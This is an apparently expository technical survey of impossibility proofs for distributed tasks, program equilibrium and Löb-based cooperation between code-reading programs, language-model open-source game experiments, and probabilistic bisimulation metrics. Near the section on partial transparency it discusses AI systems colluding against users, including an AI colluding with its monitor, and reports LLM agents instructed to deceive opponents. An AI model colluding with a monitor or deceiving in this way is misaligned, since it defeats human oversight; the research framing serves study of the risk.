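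If the nodes of a ring must choose a set that contains no two neighbours and to which no other node can be added, a symmetric port numbering makes the task impossible for identical deterministic nodes. They all join the set or all stay out, and both outcomes are wrong. Unique identifiers or random bits can break this symmetry, so nodes that have them can complete the task quickly.

### Tasks as maps between complexes

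Agents with names and private inputs cannot complete a task when they cannot learn enough about each other. The task has an input complex, an output complex and a specification of which joint outputs are allowed for each joint input. Communication turns the input complex into a protocol complex, whose vertices are the agents' local states after the last message.

Each agent must choose its output using only its local state. A solution is therefore a map that sends every vertex of the protocol complex to an output of the same agent, and every facet to a joint output that the task allows for that facet's inputs. If two facets share an agent's vertex, the agent gives the same output in both.

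Maurice Herlihy and Nir Shavit used this idea in their asynchronous computability theorem, which covers wait-free systems, where no agent may wait for another because the other may be slow or have crashed. *A dynamic epistemic logic analysis of the equality negation task* (Goubault, Lazić and colleagues, 2019) states the main result of this approach, that a task is solvable exactly when a suitable subdivision of the input complex has a map of this kind to the output complex. We can therefore prove a task impossible by showing that no such map exists, without examining every possible program.

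### Binary consensus

In binary consensus, each agent starts with a bit, and all must decide on the same bit, which must be at least one agent's input. Suppose that in each round agents a and b send each other everything they know, and at most one of the two messages gets lost. The input complex is the cycle of four edges for two private bits, and one round divides each edge into three. The output complex consists of two separate edges, "both decide 0" and "both decide 1".

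The diagram shows three of the four input edges after one round. The brackets show which inputs an agent knows, with a's bit first and a dot for an unknown bit. Each line starts at the vertex where the line above it ends.

```
a has 0, b has 0:   a[0·] -- b[00] -- a[00] -- b[·0]
a has 1, b has 0:   b[·0] -- a[10] -- b[10] -- a[1·]
a has 1, b has 1:   a[1·] -- b[11] -- a[11] -- b[·1]
```

Neighbouring local states can occur together, so they must lead to the same decision, and therefore all ten states on the path must too. But both inputs are 0 in the first line, so it allows only 0, while the last line allows only 1. No allowed map exists, so one round is not enough.

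More rounds do not make the task solvable, because the cycle stays connected. After N rounds it has 4 × 3ᴺ edges (972 for five rounds). Goubault and colleagues note that the argument applies to any connected protocol complex, including those of asynchronous message-passing systems in which only one agent may crash.

If a's messages always arrive, the complex splits in two, as in the earlier example of reliable communication, and both agents can decide on a's bit.

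Agents with unreliable messages can still reach approximate agreement, in which they decide on numbers between their inputs that are at most 1/M apart. If the inputs are 0 and 1, N rounds divide the edge between them into 3ᴺ smaller edges. The agents can space their decisions evenly along these edges, so that the decisions at the two ends of each one differ by 1/3ᴺ. Five rounds bring the agents within 1/243 of each other. No protocol can do better in the worst case, because the decisions have to go from 0 to 1 in 3ᴺ steps.

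### Set agreement and Sperner's lemma

Set agreement relaxes consensus in a different way. Three agents each start with 0, 1 or 2, and each must decide on a value that at least one of them started with. Together, they may decide on at most two different values.

In each round, every agent writes what it knows to shared memory and then reads what the others have written. Agents may act one after another or in groups that write together and then read together. Three agents can do this in 13 ways: all at once (1), one before the other two (3), two before the third (3), or one at a time (6). One round therefore divides a triangle of inputs into 13 smaller triangles.

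Consider the triangle where a has 0, b has 1 and c has 2. Two rules restrict the decisions:

- At a corner, an agent has seen only its own input. It must decide on that value, because all three inputs may be the same.
- On a side, an agent has seen at most two inputs. It must decide on one of the values at that side's ends, because the third agent may have one of these values too.

Sperner's lemma states that if the vertices of a subdivided triangle are labeled by these rules, some small triangle has a different value at each corner. That small triangle represents a possible run in which the agents decide on three different values, so every protocol for this task fails.

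In the proof of the lemma, a door is a small edge with the value 0 at one end and 1 at the other. The outer boundary has doors only on the side between the corners 0 and 1, and their number is odd because the value changes from 0 to 1 along that side. A walk starts by entering the large triangle through one of these doors. If the third corner of the small triangle it enters has the value 0 or 1, that triangle has exactly one other door, and the walk continues through it. The walk never enters a small triangle twice, so it ends either outside the large triangle or in a small triangle whose third corner has the value 2. Walks that end outside match the outer doors in pairs. Since the number of outer doors is odd, at least one walk ends in a small triangle with all three values.

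The argument does not depend on how finely the rounds divide the triangle, so it holds for any number of rounds. Binary consensus is the one-dimensional case, where a path whose ends have the values 0 and 1 must contain an edge with a different value at each end. The lemma's higher-dimensional versions show that k + 1 wait-free agents cannot limit themselves to k different values.

### What the agents would have to know

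In 2018, Goubault and colleagues translated these arguments into statements about knowledge. They represent a task as an action model in which each event is a joint decision. An event's precondition specifies the inputs for which the task allows that joint decision. An agent cannot distinguish two events in which it makes the same decision. Updating the input model with this action model gives a task model, which describes what the agents would know about the inputs if each knew only its own input and decision.

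A solution is then a map from the protocol model to the task model that preserves the agents and their inputs. Such a map cannot add knowledge. Suppose that agent a knows φ at the image of a facet X. Any facet Y that a considers possible at X shares a's vertex with X. Their images share a's vertex too, so φ is true at the image of Y. By induction on formula length, φ is also true at Y. This holds for every such Y, so a already knows φ at X. The argument applies to formulas in which "not" appears only directly before basic facts, and it extends to common knowledge.

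So we can prove that no solution exists by finding a formula of this kind that is true everywhere in the task model but false somewhere in the protocol model. Such a formula is called a logical obstruction, and it describes knowledge that the task requires but the communication does not produce.

For binary consensus, the obstruction is the formula "it is common knowledge that some input is 0, or it is common knowledge that some input is 1". This formula is true everywhere in the task model. If we start from a facet where both agents decide 0 and repeatedly move to a facet that one of the agents cannot distinguish from the current one, we only reach facets where both decide 0 and at least one input is 0. The formula is false everywhere in the protocol model, because the cycle is connected and the same kind of moves lead both to the facets where both inputs are 0 and to those where both are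 1. The agents therefore lack common knowledge, as they do in the coordinated attack problem.

Approximate agreement requires less. The necessary formula is "everyone knows that", repeated about M/2 times, followed by a fact about the inputs, and the agents can make it true with enough rounds. Goubault and colleagues left finding a logical obstruction to set agreement as an open problem, and Susumu Nishimura later found one.

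### Equality negation

Some impossible tasks have no obstruction in this language. One example is equality negation, which Lo and Hadzilacos introduced. Two agents each start with 0, 1 or 2 and output a bit, and the bits must be equal exactly when the inputs differ.

With only 0 and 1 as inputs, the agents would not even need to communicate. Agent a could output its input, and b could output the opposite of its own. With three inputs, the task is impossible for agents that exchange messages as in the consensus example. To see why, we can follow a loop through four edges of the input complex:

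```
b=2 -- a=1 -- b=0 -- a=2 -- b=2 (back to start)
```

After N rounds, each of these edges has become a path of 3ᴺ smaller edges. Each path's ends are the local states of agents that have never received a message. On the first three paths the inputs differ, so neighbouring states must give the same output, and therefore b=2 and a=2 give the same output. On the last path the inputs are equal, so the output must change at every edge. Since 3ᴺ is odd, b=2 and a=2 must give different outputs, which is a contradiction.

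Goubault and colleagues prove that no formula about the inputs and the agents' knowledge of them reveals this impossibility. The reason is that the task model is bisimilar to the input model. Link each facet of the task model to the input facet with the same inputs. Suppose a has input 1 and outputs 0. Whatever b's input is, exactly one output for b satisfies the task. Agent a's own output therefore rules out none of b's inputs, and a considers the same inputs possible in both models. (The task model is a covering of the input model, with two vertices for each input vertex, like the eight-edge cycle that covers the cycle of private bits.)

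Any formula that is true in the task model is therefore also true at the corresponding facet of the input model, before the agents have exchanged any messages. If "not" appears only before basic facts in the formula, communication cannot make it false, so it is also true in the protocol model and cannot be an obstruction. In consensus, by contrast, the task and input models are not bisimilar, because an agent with input 0 that decides 1 can conclude that the other agent's input is 1.

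To fix this, Goubault and colleagues add basic facts about the agents' decisions. Any proposed solution labels each local state with one decision. The obstruction is now the task's requirement, written as a formula: if agent a has input i and decides d, then agent b either has the same input and decides the other bit, or has a different input and decides d. Because of the loop, every labelling makes this formula false somewhere.

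This method covers every task. A given protocol can solve a task exactly when some labelling of the local states makes the formula for the task's specification true everywhere. But Goubault and colleagues acknowledge that such a formula is less informative, since it restates the task and contains no knowledge operators. Knowledge enters only through the rule that an agent always makes the same decision in the same local state. We still need an argument about the complex, such as the one about the loop, to find the facet where the formula fails.

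For a fixed number of rounds and finitely many inputs, a computer can try every possible labelling. If the number of rounds is not fixed, no algorithm can decide for every task whether some protocol solves it, even for three agents.

Agents can satisfy the requirement of equality negation on each edge of the loop separately but not on all edges together. Sheaf theory studies how local data fit together, and in 2025 Stephan Felber, Bernardo Hummes Flores and Hugo Rincon Galeana used it to characterise which tasks are solvable. A sheaf model of a task assigns to each local state the outputs its agent may choose, and to each global state the joint outputs the task allows. A solution is a global section, which selects one output at every local state so that the task allows the resulting joint output at every global state.

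### Tasks without a deadline

Agents can solve some tasks even when no fixed number of rounds is enough. Suppose that at most one message gets lost in each round and that a's messages may get lost any finite number of times in a row. For every N, the protocol complex after N rounds is still the connected cycle, so the agents cannot guarantee consensus by round N. But they can reach consensus eventually if a decides on its own bit at once and b waits until it learns that bit.

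We can analyse such cases by treating infinite runs as points in a space, as Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did in 1985 to classify the properties of programs. In their space, two runs are close if they are the same for a long time from the start.

- A **safety property** is a closed set of runs. If a run violates it, it does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair the violation.
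- A **liveness property** is a dense set of runs. Every finite beginning has a continuation that satisfies it.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "open U deal" combines the safety property that an offer stays open unless a deal is reached with the liveness property that a deal is eventually reached. In consensus, agreement is a safety property, and the requirement that everyone eventually decides is a liveness property. The assumption that a's messages do not get lost forever is also a liveness property. It excludes no finite sequence of losses, so it leaves the complex for each N unchanged.

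In 2019, Thomas Nowak, Ulrich Schmid and Kyrill Winkler applied this approach to consensus in synchronous networks that may lose messages. They measure the distance between two runs by the agent that takes longest to tell them apart, so two runs are close if at least one agent cannot distinguish them for a long time. A set of runs is open if, for every run in it, all sufficiently close runs are also in it. Consensus is solvable exactly when we can divide the possible runs into separate open sets, one for each decision, so that every run in which all agents start with the value v is in the set for v.

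The proof has two directions. Suppose a protocol solves consensus, and in some run everyone has decided 0 by round T. If some agent cannot tell another run from this one up to round T, it also decides 0 there, and by agreement so do the others. All sufficiently close runs therefore lead to the decision 0, so the runs that lead to 0 form an open set. Conversely, suppose the runs are divided into open sets, each with a decision value. Each agent waits until every run that fits what it has seen lies in the same set, and then decides on that set's value. Since the sets are open, every agent eventually decides in every run.

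In the example, one set contains the runs in which a's bit is 0, and the other contains those in which it is 1. If a's messages could get lost forever, b could never tell some runs in the first set from runs in the second, so the sets would not be open.

If the possible runs form a closed set, and there are finitely many inputs and finitely many patterns of message loss in each round, then consensus is solvable only if it can be solved within some fixed number of rounds. The rule "at most one message gets lost in each round" gives a closed set, so the earlier argument about N rounds rules out every protocol, including those with no fixed deadline.

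### Building up many rounds

Protocol complexes grow quickly. With three agents using shared memory, five rounds turn one triangle of inputs into 13⁵ = 371,293 triangles. *A categorical and logical framework for iterated protocols* (Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues, 2025) shows that a modeller only has to describe one round from a single global state, for each set of agents that may take part. The modeller can then build the complex for any set of inputs by replacing each simplex with its one-round result and gluing the results together along shared faces. Repeating this gives the next round.

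The modeller can describe a network by listing the communication graphs that may occur in a round. An arrow from a to b means that b receives a's message, and an agent without an arrow to itself has crashed. If at most one message can be lost per round, the list contains every graph with at most one arrow missing. The list can also depend on which agents are still running, for example to allow at most t crashes over the whole run.

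Goubault and colleagues prove that the complexes for all numbers of rounds together form a free algebra. This algebra serves as a transition system in which each step is one round of communication. They define a logic on it that combines knowledge with time, so a formula can express what agents will know after further rounds.

The framework makes three assumptions about communication. It happens in rounds, though agents may go through them at different speeds. It is wait-free, so the next round may involve only some of the agents. It is also oblivious, meaning that the possible patterns of communication do not depend on the agents' local states. This excludes agents that decide whom to contact after reading a reply, and mobile robots that can reach only the robots near their current position. Goubault and colleagues sketch an extension to such systems but do not fully develop it.

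## Can programs that read each other's code be proved to cooperate?

In the previous section, agents learned about each other by exchanging messages. Agents that are programs could instead read each other's source code before they act. Researchers usually study this with the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

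| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated.

### Program equilibrium

Now suppose each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

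For example, CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and earn 2 points each. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and earn at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

This cooperation is fragile because if one player adds even a comment to the code, the two programs no longer match and both defect. A list of approved programs would help only with programs its author had anticipated. Each program could instead run the other and copy its action, but then each would simulate the other simulating it, without end.

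*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that look for proofs about what the other program will do.

### Löb's theorem

These programs search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about how programs behave and what PA itself proves. In provability logic (GL), □φ means "PA proves φ".

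This box differs from the knowledge operator K_a. Since agents can only know what is true, K_aφ → φ holds for every φ. By contrast, PA can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. This is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

When φ is the contradiction ⊥, the formula □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

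The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. A general construction provides a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. If PA proves □φ → φ, it can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then the equivalent statement □ψ → φ has one too.
2. PA can check the proof of ψ, so □ψ also has a proof.
3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of φ. Since □φ → φ, it follows that φ is true.
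4. Steps 1 to 3 establish □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So PA has proved ψ.
5. Since PA has proved ψ, it can also prove □ψ. With □ψ → φ from step 4, this gives φ.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

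When two FairBots meet, both searches succeed, even though each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument at first.

Both FairBots cooperate. Let A mean that the first cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of A ∧ B would give proofs of both A and B, so PA also proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A ∧ B, so both searches succeed. The argument doesn't require the programs to be copies, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate too.

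The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. CupodBot, which sounds more generous than FairBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects against it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that two CupodBots both defect. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

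FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 points where defecting would earn 3. PrudentBot removes this weakness by cooperating only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. (PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.)

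CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself meet both conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. The first condition also makes PrudentBot unexploitable.

The second condition uses PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent.

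Some readers may think it wrong to exploit CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues reply that many things in the world fit its description, such as a cold virus that could mutate to make us sicker but doesn't, and that we don't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting our friends.

### Computing what the programs do

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, which means that their actions depend only on whether certain statements about the other program's actions are provable. We can write their definitions as modal formulas:

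- FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □(X cooperates with FairBot).
- PrudentBot cooperates with X exactly when □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot).

Here ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, so the last box expresses that PA+1 proves X defects against DefectBot.

We can find out what two modal agents do by using a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each with a step to every lower one. At each world, □φ is true if φ is true at all lower worlds. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every formula □φ is true there. The agents' actions at a world depend only on formulas of this kind, and therefore only on lower worlds, so we can work out the actions from world 0 upwards.

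When FairBot plays against FairBot, both boxes are true at world 0, so both programs cooperate there. At world 1, the only lower world is world 0, where both cooperate, so they cooperate again. The same reasoning applies at every higher world.

**FairBot against DefectBot.** DefectBot defects at every world. At world 0, FairBot's box is still true, so FairBot cooperates. At world 1 and every higher world, the box is false because DefectBot defects at world 0, so FairBot defects.

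The table shows the action of the program named first, with C for "cooperate" and D for "defect":

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The program actually takes the action that the values settle on. The lower worlds show which assumptions a proof needs. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If a statement is true from world n upwards, PA+n proves it. For example, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not, because the statement is false at world 0.

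If PrudentBot used PA for its second condition, the box for "FairBot defects against DefectBot" would be false from world 1 upwards, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot, and FairBot would defect in return.

If no box changes value from one world to the next, the programs' actions don't change either, so nothing changes at any higher world and we can stop. Each box can change only once as we move up the chain, from true to false, because each world has steps to all the worlds below it. With b boxes, the values therefore settle by world b.

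### Why a chain is enough

GL proves a formula exactly when the formula is true at every world of every finite model in which no world has a step to itself and, whenever there are steps from x to y and from y to z, there is also a step from x to z. These models can branch, so it is not obvious that checking only a chain is enough.

The height of a world is the length of the longest path that starts there. Every step leads to a world of lower height. The longest path from a world passes through every lower height, so that world has a direct step to a world of each lower height.

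We now link any two worlds of equal height, whether they are in the same model or in different ones. If one has a step to a world of height m, the other also has a step to some world of height m, and these two worlds are linked too. Boxes determine all the actions, so the formulas contain no basic facts on which linked worlds could differ. The links therefore form a bisimulation, the step-by-step matching from the first section. Every world of height n gives the formulas the same values as world n of the chain, so the chain covers all the models.

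Barasz and colleagues also checked their results with a computer program. The method doesn't cover CliqueBot, which, unlike modal agents, can treat two programs differently even if PA proves that they always act alike.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above cannot run on a computer, because no program can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that it found nothing. Critch therefore studies FairBot_k, which looks only for proofs of up to about k characters and defects if it finds none.

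To show that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate, Critch proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with itself". Suppose PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If the limit f(k) grows faster than roughly the logarithm of k, PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. The logarithm matters because writing the number k in a proof takes about log k characters. FairBot_k's limit is k, which grows fast enough. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation and that its limit grows enough with the length of the other's code.

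The theorem does not establish how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem. Until someone solves it, an engineer cannot use the theorem to choose a limit for a real program.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it has to prove that the other program's search fails. It can use PA+1 to do this when proof length is unlimited, but when length is limited, Duclaux and colleagues point out that the only remedy is a larger limit. Proving that no contradiction has a proof of up to n symbols takes at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough.

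Some outcomes therefore remain open. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it proves that its opponent is literally CupodBot. Against FairBot_k, its search for that proof fails, so it cooperates. FairBot_k should cooperate too, but it does so only if it can prove, within its own limit, that a search with the same limit fails. It is unknown whether such a short proof exists, so FairBot_k may defect.

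### Programs built on different principles

If two players use different methods to cooperate, their programs might fail to recognise each other as cooperative. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) examines four methods and finds them compatible.

One of these programs relies on simulation instead of proof. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. The random choice keeps the simulation from going on forever. When two such programs with ε = 0.1 meet, it takes ten runs on average to reach one that cooperates outright, and each earlier run then copies that action. With the payoffs above, a player who always defects against this program earns 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise. Defecting therefore earns no more on average than cooperating as long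 as ε is at most 1/2.

Löb's theorem also applies when FairBot meets the ε-grounded FairBot. If PA proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates too, whether outright or by copying FairBot. So PA proves that if the ε-grounded program's cooperation is provable, the program cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program cooperates.

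PrudentBot needs a small change because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only that the other program defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the ε-grounded program if θ is at most 1 − ε.

The fourth program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's. All four cooperate with one another, and only the program that checks for exact copies doesn't cooperate with the rest. But these four were designed to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs of this kind would have to settle on one, and the researchers' methods don't show how.

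### Which theory the programs use

Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories, as long as the theories share a suitable common core. For example, one FairBot can use PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent.

However, a FairBot with the second theory is exploitable. Suppose it meets a program that cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. The FairBot's theory proves that PA does prove a contradiction, so FairBot concludes that the other program cooperates, and cooperates too. If PA is consistent, the other program defects. FairBot's safety depends on its theory proving only true statements about the programs it meets.

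The choice of theory can also make a match easier to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues use a version of PA in which "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable symbols, so swapping them turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot_k into CupodBot with the same limit, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. Because FairBot_k is unexploitable, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. This settles an open question, but only for proof systems with this symmetry.

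Other theories avoid Löb's theorem altogether. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents logics designed to do this and leaves open whether agents based on them would cooperate.

### When programs cannot see the code that runs

All these results assume that each program sees the code the other will actually run. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. A company may keep its code secret, or publish one program and run another.

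Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other program but takes any action the player wants. They show that the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are then the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs does not solve the problem if its owner can change how it acts on other inputs.

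They also studied partial transparency, using eight simple programs. Each program receives a signal about which of the eight it is facing. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. A program cooperates if, given the signal, the probability that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with is at least α.

If the signal reflects how similarly programs behave, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a transparency of 14% for α = 0.5, 48% for α = 0.8 and 100% for α = 1. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. It is unknown whether some short proofs exist, and these results assume that they do not. If they do, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there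 is no single threshold.

Mutual defection remains a program equilibrium even with full transparency, because if both players submit DefectBot, neither gains by switching. In the simulations with full transparency, every population of the eight programs reached full cooperation, but only 97.5% of populations did with ten programs.

Levine warns that programs able to read each other could collude against their users in ways that humans cannot detect. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to model such collusion, for example between an AI system and another meant to monitor it. To prevent this, a designer may want to keep transparency between the systems below the threshold.

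### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can predict a program's behavior without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84.2% when all names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. Asking models to reason step by step helped a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%.

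This test is much easier than the problem that FairBot solves, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed, whatever the strategy does. Unlike a proof, a prediction can be wrong, so a program that cooperates whenever a model predicts cooperation can be exploited if an opponent can cause the model to make a mistake.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten runs, two agents submitted new programs ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results so far. Each pair of programs played a ten-round game and could read each other's current code. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it was useful.

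The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate how the shares of the three types would change if successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations made up entirely of cooperative agents or entirely of deceptive agents were stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to their opponent, the agents that only maximised their score took over the population.

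The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first submission and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents switched to simple strategies that respond to the opponent's past moves, similar to "tit for tat". These strategies can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without access to source code, so the experiment provides little evidence that language models would cooperate in the one-shot game by reading each other's programs.

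In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a program that responds as well as possible to the opponent's code. The model then revises the program based on the program's score and the results of software tests. They report that the method solves several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. Agents benefit from working together in these tasks, so the experiments do not test whether the programs would cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

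Language models can also write formal proofs about programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* formalises nine programs in the proof assistant Lean and reports that an automated system of AI agents re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems about how pairs of these programs play. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in the formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues. Lean checks these proofs, but people still have to make sure that the formal definitions describe the programs they care about.

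## What remains of equivalence when agents are probabilistic or learned?

Bisimulation, as defined so far, compares which steps are possible and ignores how likely they are. If a model records only that an agent may accept or reject an offer, an agent that accepts 99% of offers is bisimilar to one that accepts 1%. To compare agents that choose at random, or whose behaviour comes from training, we need a definition that accounts for probabilities.

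### Matching probabilities

In 1991, Kim Larsen and Arne Skou published a version of bisimulation for systems in which an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A probabilistic bisimulation sorts states into equivalence classes. Two states in the same class must satisfy the same facts and, for every action, have the same total probability of moving into each class.

Agents M and N both answer offers at random. The numbers in brackets are probabilities:

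```
M:   m0 --offer--> m1 (0.5)     m1 --accept--> end
                   m2 (0.5)     m2 --reject--> end

N:   n0 --offer--> n1 (0.3)     n1 --accept--> end
                   n2 (0.2)     n2 --accept--> end
                   n3 (0.5)     n3 --reject--> end
```

We can group the states into four classes: m0 and n0; the accepting states m1, n1 and n2; the rejecting states m2 and n3; and the end state. An offer takes m0 to the accepting class with probability 0.5, and n0 with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Both reach the rejecting class with probability 0.5, and the remaining steps match too, so M and N are bisimilar.

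Larsen and Skou also characterised this relation by what an observer could find out through tests. *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence* (Deng and Feng, 2017) gives an elementary proof for finite systems in which a state and an action determine the probabilities. It shows that two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every test of a simple kind with the same probability.

What should count as a match is less clear when an agent can also choose between several steps with the same action. *A New Branching Bisimulation for Probabilistic Processes* (2026) discusses a process Q1 whose action a leads to outcome U with probability 0.9 and to V otherwise. In a second state, Q2, the same action leads to U with probability 0.5. Q1 also has an internal step that stays at Q1 or moves to Q2 with equal probability. Earlier definitions that ignore internal steps allow Q1 to match an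 a-step that leads to U with probability 0.7, because taking the internal step first gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The new definition does not, because it requires a single matching a-step from every state that the internal steps may reach.

### From equivalence to distance

If N's acceptance probability changes from 0.50 to 0.51, M and N are no longer bisimilar, although few partners would notice. Out of 10,000 offers, M accepts 5,000 on average and N accepts 5,100, and chance typically shifts either count by about 50.

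In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) point out that the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments or estimates. A small error can therefore make bisimilar states look inequivalent. They replace the yes-or-no test for bisimilarity with a bisimulation metric, a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and small when their behaviour is close.

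At each step of a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, and moves to a random next state. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The value V\*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can achieve starting from state s.

*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates the metric, which dates from 2004, in a simple form:

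d(s, t) = the maximum, over all actions a, of |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · K

Here r is the reward, and K is the Kantorovich distance between the next-state probabilities after taking action a in s and in t. We can compute K by treating the first set of probabilities as piles of sand, one on each state, that we rearrange into the second set. Moving an amount p from state u to state v takes p · d(u, v) units of work, and K is the least total work needed for the rearrangement.

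The definition is circular because K depends on d. We can still compute d by starting with all distances at zero and repeatedly applying the formula to every pair of states, using the distances from the previous round, until they converge.

The metric limits how much the values of two states can differ:

|V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof follows the same rounds. For each action, the immediate rewards differ by at most the first part of the formula. If the values of any two next states differ by at most the distance between those states, the expected future values differ by at most the transport cost K.

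### A two-state example

The agent closes a deal each round with probability 0.50 in state x and 0.51 in state y. A deal is worth one point, so the expected rewards are 0.50 and 0.51. There is only one action, and γ = 0.9.

Suppose first that the agent never leaves its state. All the probability then has to move from x to y, a distance of d(x, y), so d = 0.01 + 0.9d and d = 0.1. The values of the two states are 0.50 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.0 and 0.51 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.1, which differ by exactly d.

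Now let the agent sometimes change state after a round:

| | Next state is x | Next state is y |
|---|---|---|
| From x | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| From y | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Turning the first row into the second means moving 0.7 of the probability from x to y, so d = 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.7 × d, which gives d ≈ 0.027. Iterating from zero gives 0.01, 0.0163, 0.0203 and so on. The distance is smaller than before because an agent that starts in x may soon be in y, and vice versa.

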